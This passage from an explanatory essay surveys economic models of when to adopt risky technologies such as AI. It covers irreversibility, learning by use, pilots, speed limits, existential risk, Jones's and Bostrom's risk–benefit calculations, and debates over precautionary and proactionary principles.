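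In the slower of the two cases they calculate, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. After twenty years without a disaster, a sector that would produce 100 with the old technology would produce about 113 with the new one, a gain of 13. The chance that a disaster comes this year and leaves the sector stuck is 0.084 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.2 percent. If that happened, a sector whose damage equaled its output would lose 5,000 in today's value. Its expected loss is between 10 and 11, less than the gain, so it should switch. A sector whose damage was three times its output would lose about 21,100, for an expected loss of about 44, so it should wait.

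With damages ranging from one to five times output, the last sector should switch after about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, the last sector should switch after almost 60 years.

People should be slower to adopt a technology that improves faster, for two reasons. The first is that the damage grows with the technology. Damage that starts at one unit a year and grows at 3.8 percent has a present value of 500 units when discounted at 4 percent, compared with 71 at the slower growth rate. The second is that a short delay loses less, because most of the value of a fast-growing technology lies far in the future and is still there after the wait.

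Acemoglu and Lensman show that the result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. The result is also uncomfortably sensitive to the discount rate. If r is 5 percent and everything else stays the same, the rule gives about 36 years for the slower technology and about 32 for the faster one, so the paradox disappears. The 40-year figure also depends on how long a disaster takes to appear. If that took five years on average instead of 20, full adoption at the slower growth rate would take about 21 years. Their advice to adopt gradually, and to leave the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until last, depends much less on such assumptions.

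### Why firms adopt too early

A firm deciding whether to switch makes the same comparison, but counts only the damage it would suffer itself. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, firms count the square root of the true damage, so those in a sector where the damage is five times output act as if it were about 2.2 times. Given the example's other inputs, firms complete the switch about 13 years too early with the slower technology and more than 18 years too early with the faster one.

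Firms may also adopt the new technology in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy and still make money for the platforms, so they would be among the first to adopt AI when they should be among the last. A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected damage that each firm ignores. A single rate delays every sector but cannot change the order. A government that cannot tailor the tax could instead let the less dangerous sectors choose freely and bar the others from using the technology until a fixed date. For either policy, the government needs some idea of which sectors are dangerous.

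All of this assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made this assumption for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Fisher and Hanemann called the same assumption "very important" in 1989. It suited their case, because botanists learn what a wild plant is worth by studying it rather than by ploughing up its habitat.

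### When only use reveals the danger

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks that AI is different. His 2024 paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* assumes that harm comes to light only if people use the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. In the first of two periods, society adopts AI in a share x of the economy. If AI is harmful, the chance that people find this out before the second period is also x, so full adoption is certain to reveal whether AI is harmful, while no adoption reveals nothing.

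Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and that there is a 20 percent chance that it also does damage of 4 in each period. Society values the second period at 0.9 of the first. Adoption in the first period is worth 0.2x, because 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2.

If people can reverse adoption, they abandon AI when they discover harm and otherwise adopt it everywhere. In the second period there is a 0.8 chance that AI is safe, which is worth 1, and a 0.2 × (1 − x) chance that it is harmful and nobody has noticed, which costs 3. The total over both periods comes to

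0.18 + 0.74x.

This rises with x all the way, so society should adopt AI everywhere at once.

If people cannot reverse adoption, those who have adopted AI are stuck with the damage even after everyone knows about it. The chance of discovering harm is 0.2x, the share of the economy that is stuck is x, and the loss is 3, so the discounted cost is 0.54x². The total becomes

0.18 + 0.74x − 0.54x².

This is largest when x = 0.74 / 1.08, or about 69 percent. Beyond that point, wider adoption still makes people more certain but leaves too many of them stuck if the news is bad.

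Now suppose that adoption is irreversible and that half of all harms would come to light with time, whether or not anyone used AI. Society can then learn about AI without adopting it. The total is 0.45 − 0.07x, so society should adopt nothing in the first period. With these numbers, waiting is best whenever more than 37 percent of harms would come to light with time.

| How harm comes to light | Can people reverse adoption? | Best share to adopt in the first period | Value |
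|---|---|---|---|
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 0.92 |
| Through use | No | 69% | 0.43 |
| Through time, half of harms | Yes | 100% | 0.65 |
| Through time, half of harms | No | None | 0.45 |
| Never | Either | 100% | 0.38 |

These figures come from the model's payoffs because two formulas in the 2024 conference draft contain mistakes. The formula for the highest risk at which society should still adopt a reversible AI has a minus sign where the payoffs require a plus, so it gives 61 percent instead of 39 percent. The other formula gives a share of 94 percent instead of 69 percent.

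In Gans's model, there is no reason to delay adoption that people can reverse. If adoption is irreversible, the best policy is to hold it back in about a third of the economy, even though use is the only way to learn. VoxTalks Economics' *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a podcast from the journal's panel meeting, says this reasoning turns the precautionary argument "on its head" and leaves no reason to delay, which is right only for reversible adoption.

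In the model, learning by use can justify adopting an irreversible technology whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. If the risk of harm is 27 percent, AI does more harm than good on average, and without any learning nobody should adopt it. With learning by use, society should adopt it in about 45 percent of the economy, because the chance of good news outweighs the expected loss. This holds only for a narrow range of risks, and at 29 percent the best choice is again to adopt nothing.

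### Which harms show up in use

So the advice depends on a question of fact, and the answer varies with the kind of harm. Gans accepts that testing away from the market works well for drugs, medical treatments, buildings and most physical products, which behave much the same in a trial as they do afterwards. He expects it to work badly where people change their behaviour in response. A trial of AI in schools might show that it makes students' work harder to assess and lowers their motivation, but miss new ways of learning that take several years to develop. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone is using it.

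CFCs fit neither model neatly. In Gans's model, one period of wide use would have revealed the danger, but decades of use did not, and chemists found it through theory. Governments then waited for measured damage before acting, so research alone was not enough either.

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, contrasts CFCs and leaded petrol, which governments managed to replace, with nuclear reactors. The United States chose light-water reactors for its submarines, private companies built on that experience, and other designs, some of them probably safer, fell behind. He argues that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology beforehand. But payment does not undo lasting damage, such as the lead from petrol that is still in the soil.

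Waiting does not by itself produce research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, calculates how long safety research would take at an AI company that wants to reduce the danger of losing control of its models. In the main scenario, the research has to cut the monthly danger from the final model by a factor of about 57, which takes nearly six halvings. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17 months, within the 30 months the scenario allows for development. If safety research is less than about 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule meets both the safety target and the deadline.

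Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan's inputs come from the judgements of a forecasting group. His more general result is a trade-off in timing, since research done early protects every later model but research done later may be more productive. Pausing to do the research early also sets development back less than it seems to, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. In his scenario it doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late can do the same development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

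### Trying a little first

Besides releasing or waiting, a developer can run a pilot, a small-scale release meant to find out what happens. The technology in the earlier example earns 10 in each period and has a 20 percent chance of doing harm of 80. If only use can reveal the danger, waiting is worth nothing and an immediate release is worth 4. A pilot with a tenth of the users earns 1 in the first period. If the pilot always reveals the danger and the developer can end it, it is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.

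If nobody can end the pilot, its value depends on how the harm spreads. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, a dangerous pilot does harm of 8, and the pilot is worth 7.6, still much better than a full release. But something that reproduces can do all its harm from a small start. If the pilot does the full harm of 80, it is worth −6.8, and the developer should do nothing. The Queensland researchers could have ended their pilot while the cane toads were in an enclosure, but they could not have ended one that set a few dozen toads free in a cane field.

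Gans (2024) came to favour something similar. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for a general audience, calls for more small-scale experiments, rather than a pause in AI development, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

Pilots also cost money, and Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, works out when they are worth it. Tewari, who works at an investment firm that specialises in AI, considers a company that can install an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait for better models. Installing the system costs a large sum that the company cannot recover, and the installed system may benefit from only part of later improvements. A pilot costs less and earns nothing directly, but it teaches the company how to use AI. The company can then see the next generation of models before deciding whether to install a system.

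In one of his examples, the next generation is expected to be 1.8 times as good as the present one, and an installed system would capture a fifth of the improvement. The pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and installing now −0.098. If the company designs its system to capture four fifths of the improvement, installing now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. The units are made up, and only the order of the figures matters.

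A pilot is better than waiting when what the company learns from it raises the value of its later decision by more than the pilot costs. In this example, that means a pilot is worth running if it costs less than about 0.22. A polished demonstration is worse than waiting if it teaches the company nothing it can reuse with the next model.

Like Acemoglu and Lensman, Tewari finds that faster progress can be a reason to commit later, but his reason is that the company does not want to be stuck with an old system while better ones appear, rather than the risk of disaster. If the next generation is expected to be 2.4 times as good, the pilot's value rises from 0.117 to 0.726, while the value of installing a system that captures a fifth of the improvement rises only to 0.016. His model counts only the company's own profits, not harm to other people, and assumes the company always knows in advance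 how much a pilot will teach it.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study harm to other people. They assume that the first testers teach the most and that each additional group adds less, so a small pilot can be very informative. Developers and society both prefer a pilot to a full release when they are very unsure about the harm and the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. But developers want larger pilots than they should, and in some cases go straight to full release when a pilot would be better, because they ignore most of the harm to people who do not use the system and tend to be more optimistic than everyone else. Some uncertainty remains even after a good pilot, because the long-run harm can differ from the harm in a short test.

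In their two-stage solution, a regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system or must run a pilot, and after a pilot it decides between a wider release and withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what the developer privately believes about the risk, whereas a tax would have to take those beliefs into account. As a real example of a developer choosing a pilot, they cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

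### Learning from time and use together

People usually learn about real technologies both by expanding their use and by letting time pass. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning for a firm that can expand a technology or hold it steady but can never shrink it. Sometimes learning takes both expansion and time, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for years.

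In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the firm gains more than society does if the technology succeeds, or loses less if it fails, so it tends to expand too fast. The firm also knows at least as much as the regulator, which does not know how the firm learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy does better for the regulator in the worst case than a limit on how far the firm may expand the technology at each date. The regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose itself, given the information it has, and the firm may go more slowly. The regulator revises the limit as evidence comes in, so good news from early use allows faster expansion and bad news stops it.

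That freedom matters because of what the firm knows. If a firm inclined to go too fast stays below the limit, it is probably holding back in case bad news arrives later, which is good for everyone. A tax or subsidy that pushed it up to the limit would remove that caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of the policies with this guarantee, only a speed limit would never give the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway through.

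The proof assumes that the regulator already has beliefs about how likely the technology is to be harmful, and how harmful it would be. A regulator that is far too optimistic will set a limit that is far too high, and since the firm can never shrink the technology, learning the truth later will not undo the expansion. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

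## Weighing a failure that would be final

The calculations about learning all depend on people surviving a failure and being able to use what they learn from it. After the toads were released in Queensland, people could still regret the release and warn others. Some researchers fear that a failure of very capable AI could kill everyone, or leave the survivors with no power to change anything.

### When the first failure ends the trials

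Bezos's advice to take long-shot bets works because a loser can place another bet. Suppose instead that a bet has a 90 percent chance of multiplying the player's money by 1.5 and a 10 percent chance of ruining the player for good. One round returns 1.35 times the stake on average, so a player who looks only at averages will accept every time. After twenty rounds the average result is about 400 times the original stake, but that average comes from a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, chance of a very large fortune. Otherwise the player is ruined.

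If each release carries a risk p of ending everything, the chance of surviving n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even with a 1 percent risk per release, the chance of surviving a hundred releases is only 37 percent.

Trial and error normally lowers the probability of failure, p, because engineers learn what to fix from each failure. They can't do this after a failure that ends the trials, so people have to reduce p some other way, for instance through theory, contained tests, or smaller failures of the same kind. A clean record is also weak reassurance, because anyone able to look at it will find that the final failure has not happened yet.

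### Existential catastrophe and lock-in

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, a definition close to one the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. A war that killed half of humanity would be worse than anything in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. An existential catastrophe could also happen without anyone being killed.

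Lock-in, in which particular values, rulers or institutions become permanent, is the main example of a catastrophe without deaths. Past tyrannies ended because rulers died, soldiers refused orders, subjects revolted or neighbours invaded. A ruler whose AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials would have much less to fear from refusal or revolt, and the systems could go on enforcing the same rules after the ruler's death. Well-meaning people could also cause lock-in. If the governments of 1700 had been able to make their moral views permanent, slavery would still be legal.

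In the earlier sum for the harm of a release, U was the time needed to undo it. For extinction or lock-in, U is infinite, so the sum is no help without a value for the lost future. There are at least three ways to set that value, and they lead to very different advice about AI.

### Counting humanity's whole future

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argues that avoiding extinction matters more than reaching the future sooner. If people will one day settle other star systems, every year of delay means that an enormous number of possible lives are never lived. But the future could last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a small fraction of those lives, while extinction would lose all of them.

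If the future is T years long, a delay of d years loses a share d/T. Cutting the risk of extinction by Δ saves a share Δ. The delay is therefore worth it whenever

d < Δ × T.

If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of a final failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, about the figure Bostrom gives. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Bostrom's essay the intellectual foundation of the view that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing policy or even war, a view the post rejects.

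The argument is simple, and it can justify almost anything. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom claimed that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That follows if the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, since 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ is a hundred million. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström cares a great deal about future generations, but in *Full speed ahead!* he recalls writing in 2016 that the prospect of politicians taking this claim literally made him extremely uneasy. A government that believed the claim could excuse terrible acts by pointing to a tiny reduction in risk that nobody can measure.

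Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a case for patience in *The Precipice* (2020) that depends less on such calculations. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, then take a long time to work out what kind of future is worth having, and only afterwards make irreversible choices. His reason is that earlier generations were confident about moral questions and got many of them wrong, and ours probably has too. Even centuries of reflection would be short compared with the future they protect. The proposal applies the previous section's quasi-option value to the whole species, by keeping the choice open while there is still something to learn.

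Somebody would have to stop everyone else from making permanent choices in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists this among the ways a pause in AI development could backfire, since enforcing it might require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarian rule. He also warns that a short moratorium might harden into a permanent ban. If the banned technology would have done enormous good, the ban would fit the definition of an existential catastrophe. One commenter in the paper's forum discussion doubts that a totalitarian regime could last, because without superintelligence to help it, it would sooner or later collapse. That is plausible given the history of such governments, but nobody has yet tested it with existing surveillance tools.

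### Counting economic growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford. In his first model AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as people use it, and each year of use carries a chance δ of killing everyone. People should go on using it until

v = g / δ,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money.

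Jones sets g at 10 percent a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years. If δ is 1 percent, people should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (economists call this log utility), every doubling of consumption is worth the same, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 is worth as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before.

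With γ at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which raises their consumption 55-fold and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. With γ at 3, they accept a 2 percent risk. If δ is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is less than 6, so nobody should use the AI at all. Jones says he made up his values for δ. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, he calls it surprising that people with log preferences (γ = 1) would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

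His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that society should accept, depending on what AI delivers if it works.

| What AI delivers if it works | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
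| Infinite consumption, and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7 percent risk, because there is a ceiling on how good a year of life can be and the average American is already six sevenths of the way there. Much poorer people have more to gain, so Jones expects them to accept bigger gambles.

Longer lives affect how much risk is worth accepting far more than greater wealth does. Halving the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years do not lose their value the way extra money does. Someone who cares only about staying alive should weigh the risk of dying now and the risk of dying later on the same scale.

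Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the risk that Jones finds acceptable. If AI brings infinite consumption but no extra years, and γ is 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation lives longer too. "Astronomical Waste" also counts later generations but reaches a different conclusion, because Bostrom's planner can wait until AI is safer and still get the longer lives, while Jones's must choose now or never. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay if safety research can lower the risk.

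### Counting people now alive

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people alive today and asks when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should arrive. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the decision to that of a heart patient who will die without a dangerous operation.

His simplest case is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If L₀ is the average number of years people have left without it, L₁ the number with it, and x the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives people longer lives on average when

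x < 1 − L₀ / L₁.

Bostrom puts L₀, remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, at 40 years. For L₁, life expectancy with it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives around 1,400 years. Under his rule, the launch is then worth any risk up to 97 percent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent. He has since said that he never meant 97 percent as an acceptable risk, because the rule leaves out the possibility of waiting.

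His next model includes it. The risk falls at a rate r as safety research advances, but people go on dying at a yearly rate m₀, which drops to m₁ after a successful launch. People should wait as long as the risk is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. With 40 years left on average, m₀ is 2.5 percent a year, and m₁ is about 0.07 percent. The formula gives 10.8 percent as the risk at which to launch, and the risk takes 3.1 years to fall that far. In the first year of waiting, the risk falls by almost 4 percentage points, while the chance of dying before the launch is about 2.5 percent, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk is 10.8 percent, another year of research would cut it by only about 2 points, which is too little to make up for the deaths. Launching after 3.1 years gives an average of about 1,159 more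 years of life, compared with 1,120 for launching at once and 966 for waiting 15 years until the risk is 1 percent.

Faster safety progress can make the best wait longer or shorter. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom calculates that the best choice is not to wait at all, because too many people would die before the research made much difference. The best wait is 9.4 years when research removes 10 percent a year, and 3.9 years when it removes half.

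Bostrom then assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. The remaining risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months and 25 percent a year for the following year. After that it falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and then by 2 percent a year. If the risk today is 20 percent, the best pause after the system is ready ranges from none to 1.3 years across his eight scenarios. If it is 50 percent, the range is 3.6 months to 4.1 years. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In one scenario, where the capability would normally arrive in ten years and the risk today is 20 percent, he finds it best to launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

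Many of the best pauses in his results last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows down, so their length comes largely from his assumed timetable. A developer whose safety research was still advancing quickly after two years would have reason to keep pausing. The advice to hurry beforehand also assumes that hurrying does not make the resulting system more dangerous, but it might well do so.

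He also considers tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. In his model, the tests rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### How much the answer depends on what counts

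The table shows variations on the worked case. Every row starts from a 20 percent risk that falls at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. In the last two rows, only humanity's survival counts, so the yearly loss from waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity, or the share of its future that a year's delay uses up. These rows use the same formula with m₁ set to zero.

| What counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
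|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive, who could live 1,400 years | 3.1 years | 10.8% |
| The same, but the death rate is already half as high | 6.4 years | 5.5% |
| The same as the first row, but people could live only 60 years | 8.4 years | 3.7% |
| The same as the first row, but people give up a tenth of their expected years to make humanity safer | 11 years | 2.1% |
| Humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 18 years | 0.5% |
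| Humanity's survival over a billion years, with no other risks | 88 years | 1 in 200 million |

The last row is unrealistic, since nobody can promise 88 years of steady progress. The verdicts also differ more when progress is slower. If the risk falls at 1 percent a year, people who count only their own years of life should launch at once at any risk up to about 69 percent. Someone who counts only humanity's survival, and assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk from other causes, should wait 79 years for the risk to fall from 20 to 9 percent. Ord's advice to reduce the other risks first would make that wait less dangerous, whatever the rate of AI safety research.

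### Objections to the 2026 paper

Häggström's first complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to his earlier work. Bostrom had stated this restriction, and he replied to similar criticism in the forum discussion that he regards the view as one voice in a "moral parliament" of several ethical theories, not as a complete morality. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about present citizens than about everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on amenities for today's population than on nuclear waste.

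One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive has a good life. The model assumes this indifference. Almost any politician, the critic thought, would call worldwide infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now living stayed happy. This seems the stronger point, because a modest concern for later generations is enough to change the result. In the table, giving up a tenth of one's expected years cuts the risk at launch from 10.8 to 2.1 percent.

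The formula also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Bostrom says so in a footnote. Jones makes the same assumption but notes that many people feel extinction is worse, and that their view would lead to lower limits.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people want things that a count of healthy years does not include, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for parents favours haste, and that AI could help people understand a world that already puzzles most of them. Häggström thinks the people concerned should decide, and would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom partly addresses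 this in his reply to Kulveit, where he says people can study which launch date would serve which interests without settling who should choose it.

Other critics asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. Bostrom models a sharp fall in the death rate before launch, which lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years in the first of his eight scenarios, with a 50 percent risk. He also writes that if people became confident of slowing ageing by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he assigns probabilities to many other things. He replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that treatments would be hard to provide worldwide. He said that freezing people for later revival may already work but that hardly anyone signs up. He accepted that advances in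 either would be a good reason to wait longer.

Replacing the 1,400-year gain, which some readers called arbitrary, with a million years would shorten the wait in the worked case by less than two months. A much smaller gain, such as the 60 years in the table, would lengthen it considerably. The model also assumes that everyone receives the gain, though a successful launch might extend the lives of only those who could pay for treatment. And it treats every failure as death, which leaves out lock-in under a ruler whom nobody could remove. Living under such a ruler could be worse than death, and the acceptable risk would then be lower than any figure in the table for people now alive.

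## Deciding who has to prove what

Jones and Bostrom both assume a given chance of disaster and ask whether the benefits are worth the risk. Decision-makers rarely have such a number. Developers and their critics disagree about the danger and neither side can settle the matter, so the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case and how strong the proof must be.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that rubber seals in the boosters would fail in the cold. They had worrying data from earlier flights but no proof. NASA managers challenged the advice, the company's managers withdrew it, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had to show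 that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show that a launch was safe.

### The weak and strong precautionary principles

Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Lawyers call this the weak form of the precautionary principle, and it does not require proof of safety. The Montreal Protocol fits this form, since governments agreed to cut CFCs before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole.

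The strong form shifts the burden of proof. Scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners wrote the *Wingspread Statement* in January 1998 at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The *Wingspread Statement* says that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even if "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. It does not limit the rule to serious or irreversible harm, mention the cost of precautions, or specify how much proof would be enough. If proponents had to prove that no harm could occur, nobody could meet the standard.

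An Australian court set out an intermediate position in 2006, in a dispute over a mobile phone mast that residents feared would harm their health. The judge held that the burden of proof shifts to the developer only if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage and considerable scientific uncertainty about it. The developer must then show that the threat is negligible. The mast's emissions were far below the accepted safety limit, so the judge found that there was no such threat and the burden never shifted. Under this rule, objectors must first show such a threat and considerable uncertainty about it, which is much less than proving that harm will occur.

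### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle, as he thinks almost everyone does. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that the strong form gives no guidance, because every choice carries some risk. Banning a genetically modified crop may leave people hungry, and closing nuclear plants may mean burning more coal, which also kills people. A law against any step not proved safe would forbid both the crop and the ban on it. Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to give an answer only because people notice some dangers, often new and vivid ones, and overlook others.

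Defenders of the strong form of the precautionary principle can reply that it applies only to new activities, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to change things. This makes the rule consistent, but they still need a reason to favour the status quo, which may also be killing people. Irreversibility is part of that reason, since a government can lift a ban it regrets but cannot recall toads released into the wild. This reason is weak when a maker can withdraw its product.

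Sunstein's own proposal, in his 2006 article "Irreversible and Catastrophic", is narrower. For irreversible harms, he thinks society should pay something to keep its options open, which is the reasoning behind quasi-option value. For catastrophes, he thinks regulators should count the full expected harm, including the knock-on damage to the economy and society, because people tend to treat unlikely disasters as if they could not happen. If nobody can assign even rough probabilities to the worst outcomes, he thinks it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

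Suppose that releasing a technology could bring a gain of 100 or a loss of 1,000, while waiting could bring a loss of at most 20. A regulator who followed this rule and had no idea of the probabilities would wait, because its worst case is less bad. But if the technology might also be needed to stop a pandemic that would cause a loss of 1,000, the worst cases are equally bad and the rule gives no answer. Sunstein therefore wants regulators to consider the losses a precaution would cause and whether it creates catastrophic risks of its own. His rule works best when waiting is safe and gives up little, and people dispute whether that is true of advanced AI.

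### The argument from ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) keeps the strong form's burden of proof but applies it to far fewer cases. Nassim Taleb is a former trader who writes about extreme events. He and his co-authors distinguish local harm from harm that can spread through a whole system and destroy it, which they call ruin. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. When an action risks ruin, they require its proposer to show with near-certainty that it is safe, however large its benefits.

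Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever. Multiplying an infinite loss by any probability above zero still gives an infinite loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They also argue that small risks add up over many releases, even when each one looks reasonable on its own, and that evidence from experience arrives too late to help.

The argument from infinite loss treats any chance of ruin as infinitely bad, so it ranks a one in a billion chance no better than a one in ten chance and cannot guide a choice between options that both carry some risk of ruin. Doing nothing also carries such a risk, for instance from a pandemic that a banned technology could have stopped. Treating the loss as very large but finite, as Jones does with extinction, avoids this problem, but it means weighing the possible loss against the benefits again.

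The argument from repetition is stronger, but it assumes that the risk does not fall with each release. If the first release carries a 1 percent risk of ruin and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2 percent. The argument therefore supports requiring developers to show that the risk is falling quickly, but not a ban.

Much also depends on which technologies count as capable of ruin. Taleb and colleagues call for severe limits on genetically modified organisms but not on nuclear energy, because a reactor accident stays comparatively local while a modified organism can spread. Many biologists reject this view of modified crops, which farmers have grown widely since the 1990s without causing a global disaster. Taleb and colleagues would reply, correctly, that a good record cannot rule out ruin. But by that standard a mistaken ban could last indefinitely,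 because nobody could gather the experience that would show it was a mistake.

Critics also worry about Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of enormous harm are enough to stop an action, anyone can stop anything by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper that compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings about *Challenger*, replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. The paper also rejects the complaint that these probabilities are too subjective to use, since the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. This answers the mugging objection, but the claimed probabilities could still be wrong, and critics must now argue from the evidence that experts have overestimated the danger.

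### Rules that let people go ahead

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an answer to the precautionary principle. More is a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to extend human abilities. His principle puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict an invention. They must rely on available science instead of popular fears, count the benefits that a restriction would prevent as well as the harms, and keep any restriction in proportion to the likely harm. More's reason is that few people understood the most important inventions when they first appeared.

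More's rule is close to Thierer's permissionless innovation, and both are weakest when a release is irreversible and studying its effects beforehand is impractical. In those cases, everyone who has to live with the result bears the risk of what nobody knew. The inventor of a new organism could correctly object that demanding proof of safety amounts to a ban, because nobody can predict the organism's effects without simulating the whole living world. But the people who released cane toads in Queensland could have made the same objection.

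In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make society better at absorbing harm, an approach they call resilience, instead of making either side prove its case beforehand. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people will remain in control of it. They also argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on an AI catastrophe, so governments should not base drastic measures on such estimates.

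In practice this means funding research on AI risks, requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and strengthening defences where attacks arrive. Email systems that catch fraudulent messages, for example, work regardless of who wrote the message or which model they used. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few hands, partly because they doubt the limits would last and partly because everyone would then depend on a few companies not failing. Most of their measures would help even if their forecast is wrong, which they present as a reason to adopt them.

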